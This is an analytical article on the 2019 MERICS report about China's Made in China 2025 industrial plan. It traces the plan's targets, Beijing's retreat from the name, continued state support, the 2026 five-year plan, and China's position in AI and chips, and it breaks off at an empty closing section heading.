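# Evolving Made in China 2025: the 2019 MERICS report on China's industrial policy

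## The plan, the institute and its two reports

*Evolving Made in China 2025*, by Max J. Zenglein and Anna Holzmann, is a report on China's industrial policy, meaning government action to shift an economy towards chosen industries. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, published it in July 2019. It covers Made in China 2025 (MIC25), the plan that China's State Council, or cabinet, issued in May 2015 to upgrade manufacturing in ten industries. Zenglein and Holzmann argue that Beijing stopped using the plan's name but kept carrying it out. In their account, China wanted to lead in new fields such as artificial intelligence and was content to catch up in older ones. They say European companies and research institutes, above all German ones, were helping this effort.

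### The plan of 2015

Preparation for the plan began in January 2013, when the State Council and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering to study China as a "manufacturing power". The company journal Hitachi Hyoron reports that 150 experts took part over two years. The MIIT then drafted the plan with other ministries and the Academy, according to Huanqiu's Chinese commentary *《中国制造2025》解读*. Premier Li Keqiang announced it in March 2015 at the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He wanted to turn the "workshop of the world" into a world manufacturing power, according to *Building a world manufacturing power* (2017), an article on the government's website.

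The State Council (2015) began by describing Chinese manufacturing, the biggest in the world by scale, as "large but not strong". It depended on foreign countries for core technologies and high-end equipment, had few famous brands and wasted energy. It also faced a "two-way squeeze" as rich countries rebuilt their industry and poorer ones competed for factories, while Chinese labour was getting more expensive.

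Zenglein and Holzmann call this danger the middle-income trap. A poor country can grow for a long time by making things cheaply, but growth raises wages. Eventually its factories cost too much to compete with poorer countries, while its firms are not yet productive or inventive enough to compete with richer ones. China's income had reached about 10,000 US dollars a head, and in 2018 its economy grew by 6.6 percent, the slowest rate since 1990. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had escaped the trap under governments that steered business towards strategic industries, and Beijing hoped to do the same. Zenglein and Holzmann add that the Communist Party also has a political motive, since it needs prosperity to justify its tightening grip on the country.

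The ten industries appear in the state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *国务院印发《中国制造 2025》* (2015):

- next-generation information technology
- high-end computer-controlled machine tools and robots
- aerospace equipment
- marine engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced railway equipment
- energy-saving vehicles and new energy vehicles (NEVs, the Chinese policy term for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles)
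- electrical power equipment
- agricultural machinery
- new materials
- biomedicine and high-performance medical devices

Artificial intelligence is not an industry of its own here. Zenglein and Holzmann place it under next-generation information technology.

The plan covers only the first decade of a longer strategy with three milestones. China was to join the manufacturing powers by 2025, reach the middle level of that group by 2035, and be in its top rank by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Zenglein and Holzmann label these stages "major manufacturing power", "global manufacturing power" and "leading manufacturing superpower", which makes the middle one sound grander than it does in Chinese. MERICS went further on its web page for their report and wrote that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to be global leaders in the ten industries by 2025. The State Council's goal for the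 country as a whole was only to join the manufacturing powers by then.

Most of the plan's numerical targets have little to do with foreign competitors. The plan has twelve main indicators, with target values for 2020 and 2025. For example, manufacturers' spending on research and development was to rise from 0.95 percent of revenue in 2015 to 1.68 percent in 2025, and the use of numerically controlled machines in key production processes from 33 to 64 percent. Industry was to cut its energy intensity by 34 percent over the same decade. The exception was a target for Chinese suppliers to hold 70 percent of the home market for core components and important basic materials by 2025.

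### Smart manufacturing and Industry 4.0

Smart manufacturing (some translators write "intelligent manufacturing") relies on networked machines, sensors, software and data. It is part of the plan for all ten industries, and the idea owes much to Industry 4.0, the German programme for digital, networked factories. The "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution, in which machines exchange sensor data and adjust production by themselves. The first revolution came with steam and water power, the second with electricity and mass production, and the third with the robots and programmable controllers of the 1970s.

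The Academy of Engineering took up the German concept in its preparatory work, but Chinese usage is looser. Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues (2016), in *Made in China 2025*, the first MERICS study of the plan, found that Chinese definitions often mix the third industrial revolution with the fourth. They adopted the same broad meaning because many Chinese factories still worked with the tools of the second. In 2015, Chinese industry had 19 robots per 10,000 workers, against 176 in the United States, 301 in Germany and 531 in South Korea. Under this definition, a conventional welding robot counts as smart manufacturing, so a tally of Chinese "smart" projects may include much equipment that German factories had used for years.

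### The Technology Roadmap

The market-share targets that alarmed foreign governments came mostly from a second document, the Technology Roadmap (State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, 2015). Work on it started in April 2015, before the plan was public. The foreword to the Chinese original (国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会, *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图*, 2015) credits 48 members of the Academy, more than 400 other experts, and company executives. For each field, the drafters estimated demand, set goals (usually for 2020 and 2025), and listed the products and technologies to develop.

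The State Council had named robots as a field for breakthroughs, and the Roadmap set numerical targets for it. Chinese brands were to sell half of all industrial robots in China by 2020 and more than 70 percent by 2025. The same targets applied to the market share of Chinese-made key parts. Robots were to run for an average of 80,000 hours between failures by 2020, and one or two Chinese makers were to rank among the world's top five by 2025. Other fields had the same type of target, though the levels varied widely.

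| Market-share targets in the 2015 Roadmap | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone chips | 35% | 40% |
| Industrial robots of Chinese brands | 50% | over 70% |
| High-end machine tools and basic manufacturing equipment | over 70% | over 80% |
| New energy vehicles of Chinese brands | over 70% | over 80% |
| New and renewable energy equipment with Chinese intellectual property | – | over 80% |
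| High-end farm machines such as large tractors and cotton pickers | 30% | 60% |
| Large passenger aircraft for main routes | over 5% | over 10% |

Wübbeke and colleagues highlighted three of these figures in their summary: 40 percent for mobile phone chips, 70 percent for industrial robots and 80 percent for renewable energy equipment, all by 2025. Such figures are in effect self-sufficiency rates, the share of a product used in China that Chinese suppliers provide. In the original, the drafters "expected" the chip figure, which leaves out Taiwanese companies. The robot figure depends on the brand and the energy figure on who owns the intellectual property, so a foreign company could not have helped to meet either simply by building a factory in China.

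Whether these targets were government policy is disputed, and Wübbeke and colleagues called them "semi-official". The MIIT insisted that the Roadmap was a scientific document without policy implications. The foreword partly supports this, describing the Roadmap as a consultative report for reference. But it also invites financial institutions to back companies that work on the listed products, and a vice premier led the committee that issued the Roadmap. The MIIT also put the text on its website, according to USITO's *China Publishes Green Paper on Manufacturing Technology Innovation Roadmap*. Vice Premier Ma Kai endorsed the Roadmap, and Zenglein and Holzmann cite a later report for Chinese officials in which the committee and the Academy called it authoritative.

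Wübbeke and colleagues suspected that ministries and state institutes passed local-content targets to companies through internal or semi-official papers because an open demand for local content could violate China's obligations in the World Trade Organization. They present this as an inference from the pattern of documents. The German ambassador wrote to the minister, Miao Wei, to ask about localisation targets for electric vehicles, and had received no answer when their study went to press. The Roadmap is probably best understood as a signal of where public money and official favour would go, which can influence companies without binding them.

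The committee promised a revision every two years. Ma (2018) reported in the China Daily article *Made in China 2025 roadmap updated* that the new edition, dated 2017, came out on 26 January 2018. Zenglein and Holzmann point out that the drafters raised targets where China already looked strong. For instance, the 2025 target share for Chinese new energy vehicles rose to 90 percent.

### The 2016 study

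Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, founded MERICS in 2013. In December 2016, the institute published its first long study of the plan, written by Jost Wübbeke, Mirjam Meissner, Max J. Zenglein, Jaqueline Ives and Björn Conrad. They read Chinese policy documents, trade journals and newspapers, analysed patents and subsidies, and interviewed more than 60 experts from companies, associations and politics in China and Europe.

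Their main argument was that China wanted to replace foreign technology with its own, first at home and then increasingly on world markets. They found terms such as "indigenous innovation" and "self-sufficiency" throughout the plan, and they thought the Roadmap's market shares expressed the same aim in figures. They expected foreign suppliers to earn well at first, because China could not yet make the machines it needed, but they expected those opportunities to shrink sharply within a decade.

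MERICS was more sceptical about the plan's chances than the subtitle of its study, "The making of a high-tech superpower", might suggest. It expected a small group of manufacturers and technology suppliers to reach a high level, dominate the Chinese market and compete hard abroad, but thought a broad upgrade of Chinese industry within the decade would probably fail.

The argument for this is that the push for new machines came largely from companies in Germany and the United States, but from the government in China, where most firms hesitated. Chinese wages were still moderate, many companies enjoyed political protection from competition, and workers who could run advanced equipment were scarce. In one survey, 21 percent of Chinese enterprises said they were testing or using Industry 4.0 applications, compared with 40 percent of German ones.

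But local governments were rushing ahead. Wübbeke and colleagues counted nearly 40 existing or planned robot parks. They also found that 21 cities and five provinces had pledged almost 40 billion yuan in subsidies for industrial robots, twice the size of the new national fund for advanced manufacturing. Combined local output targets for robots exceeded the likely size of the Chinese market. Subsidies on this scale could build a few strong producers, but much of the money would be wasted, and it would do little for barely automated factories that had no use for robots.

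### The 2019 report and its verdict

Zenglein was the only one of the five authors who also wrote the second report. He was an economist who had worked for the German Chamber of Commerce in Shenzhen and Beijing, and by then he headed MERICS's economic research programme. His co-author, Holzmann, was a MERICS analyst who specialised in Chinese industrial policy and emerging technologies. She had studied business and Chinese in Austria, Australia and China, and worked in Austria's IT industry.

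In January 2019, while the report was still in preparation, Zenglein presented the European and German view of the plan at a conference at Stanford University. The presentation is available as an Asia Society video, *The European Perspective on 'Made in China 2025'* (2019). MERICS announced the report on 2 July.

Evolving Made in China 2025 draws on a year of work, mostly on Chinese policy documents. To follow the plan through the bureaucracy, the researchers searched a legal database for every central government document from May 2015 to December 2018 that mentioned it by name. This is a sound way to measure official attention, but it does not distinguish serious programmes from documents that mention the plan out of duty, and it misses policies that pursue the same aims under another label. Research trips to China, Japan and Taiwan partly corrected for this. In 2018 the researchers visited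 a few pilot projects in Jiangsu province and got the impression that what looked promising on paper did not always produce measurable results. For privacy reasons, they do not name the people outside MERICS who helped them, so readers cannot judge how widely they consulted.

Zenglein and Holzmann judge the plan more favourably than the 2016 authors did. They see "clear inefficiencies", among them overcapacity and badly spent funds, but call the plan "a forceful catalyst for industrial upgrading". Part of the difference comes from the standard each report used. The earlier authors asked whether the plan would transform China's whole manufacturing base within ten years. Zenglein and Holzmann proposed treating it as a tool for steering companies and local governments towards national priorities, and by that measure it was working. Both verdicts can be right, since a government can redirect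 officials and investors while most factories stay as they were.

The second test is also easier to pass. Policy documents and new industrial parks are good evidence that people were responding to Beijing, but weaker evidence that the plan had made Chinese industry more productive. Zenglein and Holzmann also mention fields where China had forged ahead, such as 5G mobile networks and high-speed rail. Rail is a doubtful example because the State Council had already, in May 2015, listed high-speed trains among the country's breakthroughs.

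*Evolving Made in China 2025* concedes that the plan's overall success is hard to measure. The plan's targets range from market shares and quotas for smart equipment to patents per 100 million yuan of revenue and the creation of quality brands, and the result depends on which ones are counted. This warning is fair for the Roadmap, because a gain in tractors and a shortfall in aircraft cannot be measured on a common scale. It applies less to the State Council's own twelve indicators, most of which have a starting value and all of which have a deadline.

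## How Beijing dropped the name and kept the policy

Anyone can check whether Beijing stopped using the name Made in China 2025 by looking for it in official texts. It is harder to show that the policy continued, because much of the evidence is documents and projects that carried the name.

### The name disappears

For three years Chinese officials spoke openly about the plan. In March 2018 the industry minister, Miao Wei, was still explaining its priorities for the year, including demonstration zones, innovation centres and more openings for foreign investors. According to Zenglein and Holzmann, foreign criticism largely surprised the leadership. In 2018 the United States cited the plan in its case for tariffs, and Beijing began to play it down.

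The first sign came on 25 June, when Reuters reported that Beijing was softening its message about the plan. Four days later China Digital Times, a website that publishes leaked censorship orders, posted an instruction to the media about the trade war. Zenglein and Holzmann rely on this leak for their claim that Beijing told the media to cut back their coverage, so that step is less certain than those that left a public record.

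In August, the MIIT made a small change to the title of its funding guidelines. The 2017 guidelines were for "Industrial Transformation and Upgrade (Made in China 2025)" funding. The 2018 title left out the words in brackets, though the ministry was still paying for industrial upgrading. The change appears in Zenglein and Holzmann's endnotes, but they do not comment on it.

On 12 December 2018, Caixin Global reported that the plan was missing from the list of central policies for local governments to carry out in 2019. Some observers speculated that Beijing would abolish it. Later that month, Xi Jinping did not mention it at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where the leadership sets economic priorities. Zenglein and Holzmann date this conference to 2019, but that must be a slip, because the government web page they cite is from December 2018. On 5 March 2019, Premier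 Li Keqiang, who had announced the plan four years earlier, left it out of his Government Work Report to the National People's Congress.

The term "self-sufficiency rate", which had alarmed foreign critics, largely disappeared from policy papers and economic targets as well. Three MIIT web pages that Zenglein and Holzmann had used were offline by the time they published, though ministries take down old pages for many reasons.

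### What carried on

Zenglein and Holzmann compared the premier's work reports from 2015 to 2019 with the plan to show that only the wording had changed. The table summarizes their comparison for three of the five years.

| Theme | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing superpower | Speed up the change from a major power to a superpower | Improve the policies for becoming one | Speed up the building of one |
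| Smart manufacturing | Persist in making industry smart | Make it the main direction | Expand "Smart+" |
| Quality | Support industries such as high-end equipment | Move industry towards the middle and high end | Promote high-quality development |
| Regions | Refine policies for different regions | Improve the regional layout | Promote coordinated development |

This is weak evidence. Li clearly still wanted a strong manufacturing industry in 2019, but nobody had doubted that. Almost any Chinese premier would promise better quality and balanced regional development, and the comparison leaves out market shares and import replacement, the goals foreign governments objected to.

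Under a leading group for manufacturing, ministries had built what officials called the "1+X" system, made up of the State Council's plan (the "1") and eleven supplements (the "X"). Seven supplements came out in July and August 2016, covering service-oriented manufacturing, quality brands, innovation centres, industrial foundations, green manufacturing, smart manufacturing and high-end equipment. The other four, on pharmaceuticals, the information industry, new materials and skilled workers, followed in January and February 2017. Zenglein and Holzmann treat the last of them as the end of policy design and the start of implementation. All eleven predate the retreat, so they are not evidence that officials kept working on the policy afterwards. But at least three set out programmes that ran until 2020, and Zenglein and Holzmann report no sign that Beijing withdrew them.

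Of the 31 provinces and municipalities, 28 published their own versions of the plan, as did some cities and counties. Zhejiang province chose eleven industries, its city of Ningbo six, and Yuyao, a smaller city under Ningbo, four. All three set higher targets for patents than Beijing had. Zenglein and Holzmann found that local officials all too often relabelled schemes they already had to share in the money and prestige. This complicates any count based on the name, because officials could add or drop the label without changing the work.

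The report's best-known number comes from its count of central government documents that mention the plan. The government had issued 445 by the end of 2018, 39 percent of them in 2016, 36 percent in 2017 and only 11 percent (48) in 2018. The fall could mean that officials did less work on the plan or only that they used its name less often.

The order to the media cannot explain the whole drop either. In 2017 ministries issued about 160 such documents, or about 80 every six months. Had they kept up that pace until June 2018, they would have exceeded the total for all of 2018 before the order went out. The decline therefore probably began earlier, perhaps because officials had finished most of the drafting.

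Pilot projects are better evidence, since officials had to choose a particular site, company or product for each one. The central government had launched almost 4,000 projects of at least 20 types since 2015, and had announced about 90 percent of them in the last two years. The largest group, green manufacturing, grew from 433 new projects in 2017 to 1,213 in 2018, while the number of documents naming the plan fell by about 70 percent.

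Still, "project" is a loose term here. The green group includes product designs as well as factories, and another group, "industrial champions", consists of companies, products and business incubators. A long list does not show how much anyone built or invested, and the authors already had doubts about results after the Jiangsu visits.

Beijing also named 31 pilot cities, starting with Ningbo in August 2016, and in 2018 it focused on upgrading such places to "national demonstration zones". Pilot areas accounted for 13 of the 20 most promising smart manufacturing hubs in a ranking by Chinese research institutes, though this may only be because Beijing had picked places that were already strong.

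The new zones were part of an effort to stop local governments from all investing in the same things. A central scheme divided industry into more than 50 branches and 115 smaller fields, and each province was supposed to build on its own strengths. Yet almost half of the provinces and municipalities ended up focusing on chips, and Zenglein and Holzmann doubted that the scheme would prevent waste.

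The strongest evidence that officials kept working on the plan after they stopped publicising it comes from the national manufacturing innovation centres, in which alliances of companies take a technology from research to commercial use. Beijing planned 15 by 2020 and 40 by 2025, and Zenglein and Holzmann counted 12 by mid-2019. According to their map, six of the twelve date from July 2018 or later, after the order to the media, though two of those six had only received approval. The six include centres for chips and smart sensors in Shanghai and one for lightweight car materials in Yantai.

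### The money

Zenglein and Holzmann give several funding figures but no total. In November 2016 the state-owned China Development Bank pledged about 300 billion yuan to the plan over five years. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) kept a database of major projects to match them with finance, and in 2017 more than 600 of these projects received around 400 billion yuan. By March 2018 there were reportedly more than 1,800 government industrial investment funds with a combined size of about 3 trillion yuan.

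Many such funds are government guidance funds. A public body puts in some of the money and brings in other public and private investors, and the fund invests in companies in favoured industries. The best-known example is the national chip fund, which raised 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and sought up to 300 billion in its second in 2018. This lets a government support an industry with more than its own budget, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the money is public.

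Adding up the sums would give a meaningless figure. Pledges were often much larger than the amounts that banks and funds paid out, and local governments, to show loyalty to Beijing, overstated what they had collected. Some money could also be counted twice, because state banks and companies invest in the funds as well as lending or spending directly. Not all of the money was raised because of the plan. Five of the 16 national funds that Zenglein and Holzmann list as promoting the plan were older than it, and the oldest, for shipping, dates from 2009. The newest, for strategic emerging industries, dates from December 2018, the month the plan disappeared from the list of local priorities.

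In March 2019, in the same week as Li's speech, Lou Jiwei, China's finance minister from 2013 to 2016, publicly called the plan's aims unrealistic and the initiative a waste of taxpayers' money. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that he considered it "all talk, no action". Soon afterwards Beijing replaced him as head of the national social security fund. Zenglein and Holzmann find it "conceivable" that his criticism played a part, but they have no direct evidence.

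*Evolving Made in China 2025* presents Lou as a sign of the dispute between officials who favour markets and officials who favour state direction. His view is also awkward for the report's argument, because if the plan was mostly talk, as he claimed, Beijing had less policy to keep. Lou was known to support market reform, so his hostility is not surprising. But he was finance minister when the plan began, and the ministry helped to pay for it.

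### State support after 2018

*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce in May 2025, has better financial data, covering several kinds of state support up to 2023. The Chamber represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, and some of the report's evidence comes from a survey of Chamber members. The figures on taxes, grants and funds do not depend on that survey.

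Tax relief meant to encourage innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, almost tripling after Beijing had begun to drop the plan's name. The share of companies receiving such relief more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. State investment through guidance funds rose more than five-fold between 2015 and 2020, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase came after 2018.

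The average direct grant to a listed company, by contrast, rose by 80 percent between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy grew. Rhodium Group also did not find the intended shift towards the plan's industries, since companies in other sectors gained at least as much. Average grants grew faster than the economy only in power generation and next-generation information technology. Looking only at grants, one could conclude that the plan had changed very little.

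Rhodium Group's explanation is that Beijing preferred indirect support, which costs the budget less at first and is harder to challenge under world trade rules. Its analysts also found that major banks named national plans, including the Technology Roadmap, as guidance for their lending.

This is evidence for Zenglein and Holzmann's claim that support continued, but the tax figures need some caution. Much of the relief came from larger deductions for research spending, which companies can claim whatever they make. Rhodium Group distinguishes such economy-wide measures from industrial policy, though it found that tax relief matched the plan's priorities more closely than grants did. Its figure of 445 policy documents comes from MERICS, so it does not independently confirm the MERICS count.

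### From growth to self-reliance

Zenglein and Holzmann wrote that Beijing kept adjusting the plan but that its long-term objectives remained "unchanged". Andreas Mischer (2025), one of their former research interns, agrees in the MERICS comment *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible* that Beijing dropped the slogan and continued the project, but he thinks the aim became wider. In his account, the plan was at first mainly a way to avoid the middle-income trap. After the United States restricted the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, the overriding goal became self-reliance, which meant bringing whole supply chains inside China's borders.

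A government that wants growth can let textile mills and simple assembly plants move to poorer countries while it supports more productive industries, but one that wants to survive being cut off from foreign suppliers needs those simple factories too. Mischer says that Beijing now supports older, lower-end industries to stop them from leaving, and that in late 2023 the MIIT published a plan to upgrade sectors such as steel and petrochemicals. The new goal also makes losses easier to accept. At least a fifth of China's industrial companies were losing money, but the leadership seemed willing to accept this in the hope that some would achieve a decisive breakthrough.

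Xi stated the new priority in a 2020 speech cited by Rhodium Group. He called for a domestic production and supply system that was "independent, controllable, safe, and reliable" and could keep the economy running in extreme circumstances.

The 2015 plan already had a target for Chinese-made components, and Mischer accepts that self-reliance was "part of the mix". Zenglein and Holzmann had predicted that the conflict with Washington would strengthen Beijing's wish for technological independence. They were right about the direction, but "unchanged" is too strong for a policy that acquired a new main purpose and spread well beyond its ten industries.

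### The plans of 2026

In May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Xi Mulls New Made-in-China Plan Despite US Call to Rebalance* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials were drafting a successor to Made in China 2025 for the next decade, with chip-making equipment among its priorities. Others soon spoke of "Made in China 2035", but Beijing does not appear to have published a plan under that name by early December 2026. Jiao Xinwang, president of the China Manufacturing Think Tank, predicted in MNI's *China To Stabilise Manufacturing's Share Of GDP* in June 2025 that the next version would come with less fanfare and that the next five-year plan would stress manufacturing's share of the economy.

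That five-year plan, China's fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030. The legislature approved it on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. In the plan, the government promises to keep manufacturing's share of the economy at "an appropriate level", much as Jiao had expected. It also promises "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology.

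The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* still includes all ten industries targeted in 2015. In EUCLERA's English translation, the emerging industries include information technology, robotics, aerospace, new materials, biopharmaceuticals and "intelligent connected" new energy vehicles. Machine tools, advanced ships, high-speed trains, turbines and farm machinery appear under industrial foundations. It adds "industries of the future", such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

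Even the old slogan about manufacturing is still in use. The translators render it as a country "strong in manufacturing", which sounds more modest than the MERICS report's "manufacturing superpower", but the Chinese term, *zhizao qiangguo*, is the same. Hu and Wei (2026), in *锚定强国建设目标 铺就高质量发展路径*, put it first among the new plan's 16 "strong country" goals.

But this does not prove that the 2015 plan shaped the 2026 one, because both continue older policies. Beijing made "indigenous innovation" a central goal in 2006 and started a programme for "strategic emerging industries" in 2009, a label that still appears in the 2026 plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) treats Made in China 2025 as part of a continuum. Officials would probably have kept promoting robots and new materials without the 2015 plan.

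One change is that none of the new plan's twenty main indicators is a market share for Chinese manufacturers. The government also says it will make industrial policy more general, monitor excess capacity and curb "vicious competition", though this is hard to reconcile with the long lists of favoured products in the same document. The State Council seems aware of the problem. At a meeting on 5 June 2026, it again made smart manufacturing the main focus and called for the use of government investment funds, but it also warned against herd investment and unnecessary construction (Science and Technology Daily, *China to Advance Smart Manufacturing*, 2026).

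Beijing also still uses the familiar instruments. At a briefing in August 2026, an MIIT vice minister said China would continue to build and use the national innovation centres. A colleague announced a goal of about 100 demonstration parks and 1,000 demonstration companies by 2035, according to *产业升级再提速 “十五五”加快推进新型工业化* (Cui, 2026).

Ministries have issued detailed plans for individual industries, much like the eleven supplements of 2016 and 2017. Xinhua's *China's emerging, future industries achieve momentum via new blueprints* (2026) mentions plans for electronics, pharmaceuticals and renewable energy, among others. The five-year plan now fills the role Made in China 2025 had in the "1+X" system, without a title that foreign governments can single out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) describes the result as "more systemic and pervasive" than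 before. The Chamber has an interest in emphasizing the threat, but the range of the new plans supports its description.

One of the 2016 supplements covered industrial foundations, the basic parts, materials and software that other manufacturing depends on. On 22 October 2026 the MIIT and other departments issued a new five-year plan on the same subject, which aims to significantly reduce weaknesses in these foundations by 2030. In Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan to strengthen industrial foundation, upgrade manufacturing* (2026), Zhou Ji of the Chinese Academy of Engineering calls them "large but not strong", the phrase the State Council used in 2015 for Chinese manufacturing as a whole. He considers chips and industrial software especially vulnerable.

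## Artificial intelligence, smart manufacturing and the technologies they depend on

In 2026, Zhou Ji worried about China's weakness in chips. Zenglein and Holzmann had already in 2019 called dependence on foreign technology China's "Achilles heel". They still expected China to lead the world in some fields, because they thought Beijing had different ambitions for old and new technologies.

### Catching up and leapfrogging

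In older high-tech fields, such as aircraft, machine tools and software engineering, foreign companies had decades of experience that Chinese companies could not quickly match. According to Zenglein and Holzmann, Chinese planners had more or less accepted this and were content with products one or two generations behind the best, as long as these were good enough for China's huge home market. In new fields, the planners wanted to leapfrog, which means taking the lead in a new technology without first catching up in the older one. A company that had never made a good petrol engine could still make a good electric car, and no foreign rival had a long head start.

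The evidence is better for the new fields than for the old ones. In 2016 the party's Central Committee and the State Council published an innovation strategy with the stated aim of getting ahead of other countries in this way. For the older fields, Zenglein and Holzmann infer the planners' attitude from their policies without citing a document that states it. The Technology Roadmap of 2015 does not suggest resignation, since it set the same 2025 target for high-end machine tools as for new energy vehicles, over 80 percent of the Chinese market. But companies can win a large share of a protected market with mediocre products, so a high target is compatible with modest technical ambitions.

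*Evolving Made in China 2025* used passenger jets as its main example. It predicted that the single-aisle C919 and the wide-body CR929 would take business from Airbus and Boeing over the next ten years, first in China and increasingly abroad. Daniel Blaugher and Benton Gordon (2025) review the jets' progress in *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first C919 reached an airline in 2023. The state-owned manufacturer delivered 13 in 2024, enough for about 7 percent of Chinese demand, and its wide-body jet was still at the design stage. The C919 burns more fuel than comparable jets and has a shorter range. Only Chinese-owned airlines had placed confirmed orders, and the European regulator did not expect to certify it before 2028. So a "good enough" jet has succeeded only in China,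 where state-owned airlines dominate the market and guarantee sales.

### The battery example

Zenglein and Holzmann use electric-vehicle batteries to show how leapfrogging works. The government first supports companies in a new field financially. It then creates demand through regulations and tax breaks, which turns a niche product into a mass product. Companies rush in and build more factories than the market needs. This is usually wasteful, but in a new industry it can have "perverse positive effects", because the extra capacity helps Chinese companies to dominate the home market and then the world market. Know-how also builds up in China, and foreign companies have to go there to keep up.

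By 2017, seven of the ten largest battery companies were Chinese, and together they had 53 percent of the world market. The expansion planned in China was about three times as large as in the rest of the world.

Blaugher and Gordon note that from 2015 to 2019, an electric vehicle qualified for central government subsidies only if it had a Chinese-made battery. Local governments meanwhile bought electric buses and taxis and subsidised charging points. The 53 percent therefore partly reflects a rule that shut foreign batteries out of the subsidised market, and does not prove that Chinese batteries were already better or cheaper. The Chinese battery companies used those years to grow, and one of them, CATL, now has over 40 percent of the world market for large storage batteries.

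The excess capacity also hurt profits. Most electric-vehicle and battery companies in China are unprofitable, according to Blaugher and Gordon, and past government support has kept struggling firms in business. The method Zenglein and Holzmann describe can increase market share without creating a healthy industry.

### Three layers of technology

Zenglein and Holzmann summarise China's strengths and weaknesses in a figure titled "House of Cards". The top layer consists of "future technologies" such as facial recognition, autonomous driving and smart cities, where China is strong. The middle layer consists of "core technologies", including artificial intelligence (AI), electric-vehicle batteries and industrial robots. The bottom layer, where China is weakest, consists of what they call foundational technologies, the inputs on which other technologies depend. These are semiconductors, new materials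 and basic research.

The figure has no scale, and its middle layer groups technologies as different as batteries, in which Chinese companies already led the world, and robots, in which they were far behind. Trade data still support the general point. Excluding computers and telecoms equipment, China imported more high-tech goods than it exported. It also spent nearly 2.2 percent of its GDP on research and development, slightly more than the European Union, but its companies earned less from such investment than companies in advanced economies did.

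AI depends on chips as well as software, so losing access to foreign chips would hurt Chinese AI. Developers need chips to train a facial recognition system on millions of images, and their customers need chips to run it. If foreign suppliers stop selling the best ones, Chinese developers have to make do with slower chips or fewer of them, however good their software is.

Zenglein and Holzmann's cases were ZTE and Huawei, which got into serious trouble when US measures cut them off from foreign chips and other components. Neither was mainly an AI company, so applying their experience to AI was a forecast, though a well-grounded one. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department had proposed export controls on emerging technologies, including eleven kinds of AI technology, among them AI chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China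 as a whole.

Huawei's later history also shows that a cut-off can push a country to develop substitutes. Blaugher and Gordon report that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produced an advanced phone chip for Huawei with older machines that the export controls did not cover. This surprised many experts. But the method was inefficient, and they doubted that it could meet all of China's demand.

### Smart manufacturing, AI and private companies

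Zenglein and Holzmann expected smart manufacturing and AI to have lasting effects across many industries. They called smart manufacturing the backbone of Made in China 2025. By 2019 China had more than 530 industrial parks for smart manufacturing. About 21 percent of them focused on big data, 17 percent on new materials and 13 percent on cloud computing.

The label must have been broad, since a park for new materials would not obviously contain smart factories. The number of parks is a poor substitute for measuring progress toward the State Council's (2015) targets. Its pilot projects for smart manufacturing were to cut operating costs, production times and defect rates by 30 percent each by 2020, and by 50 percent by 2025. Zenglein and Holzmann do not give results for these targets.

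The term "AI" was just as broad. In an MIIT scheme, the AI industry starts with smart sensors, neural-network chips and open-source software platforms, which manufacturers build into industrial robots, connected cars, drones, translation systems and surveillance cameras that recognise faces. It also includes supporting services, such as faster networks and internet security systems. The scheme counts chips as part of the AI industry, whereas the "House of Cards" figure puts them on a different layer from AI. China's AI industry therefore looks weaker under the ministry's definition than under one that covers only software.

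Zenglein and Holzmann give private companies most of the credit for China's progress in AI, facial recognition and digital payments. The state regulated these fields lightly and let companies compete for profit. Large technology companies also influenced policy, and their interest in AI was one reason Beijing came to emphasise it.

Once a company led a field of national importance, the party expected it to align its investment and research with government goals, such as secure supply chains and technologies for surveillance and the military. The best-known case is the "national AI team" that the government began to recruit in 2017. Its members included the internet companies Baidu and Alibaba and the AI specialists iFlyTek and SenseTime. Zenglein and Holzmann warned that party cells and state demands could turn such companies into "quasi-SOEs" (near state-owned enterprises) and make them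 less successful.

The annex to *Evolving Made in China 2025*, a selection of leading companies, suggests that the two speeds are also related to ownership. All eleven companies listed for aircraft and space, ships and railways are state-owned. In next-generation information technology, 14 of 16 are private, including every company listed for AI. This fits the report's account, but makes it harder to credit the plan with China's strength in AI. If private companies succeeded because the state left them alone, industrial policy may have mattered less in AI than in batteries.

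### Was AI part of the plan?

Zenglein and Holzmann are inconsistent about whether AI is part of Made in China 2025. They place it under next-generation information technology, but a chart of China's innovation policies shows AI as a separate strategy beside Made in China 2025. Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that AI was "not originally part" of the plan.

The plan itself mostly supports Rhodium Group. AI is not one of its ten industries. The State Council's list of technologies in which countries were seeking breakthroughs includes 3D printing, mobile internet, cloud computing, big data, bioengineering, new energy and new materials, but not AI. The chapter on combining information technology with industry does not name AI either, but it calls for robots and machine tools that can perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act on them, which are hard to build without some form of AI.

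The two accounts are about different years. In 2015 the plan promoted machines that would use AI, along with the chips and data that AI needs, but did not make AI a goal of its own. By 2019 Beijing had a separate AI policy that overlapped with the plan, and Zenglein and Holzmann described the two together. China's later success in AI therefore should not be counted as meeting a target set in 2015.

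### Results by 2025

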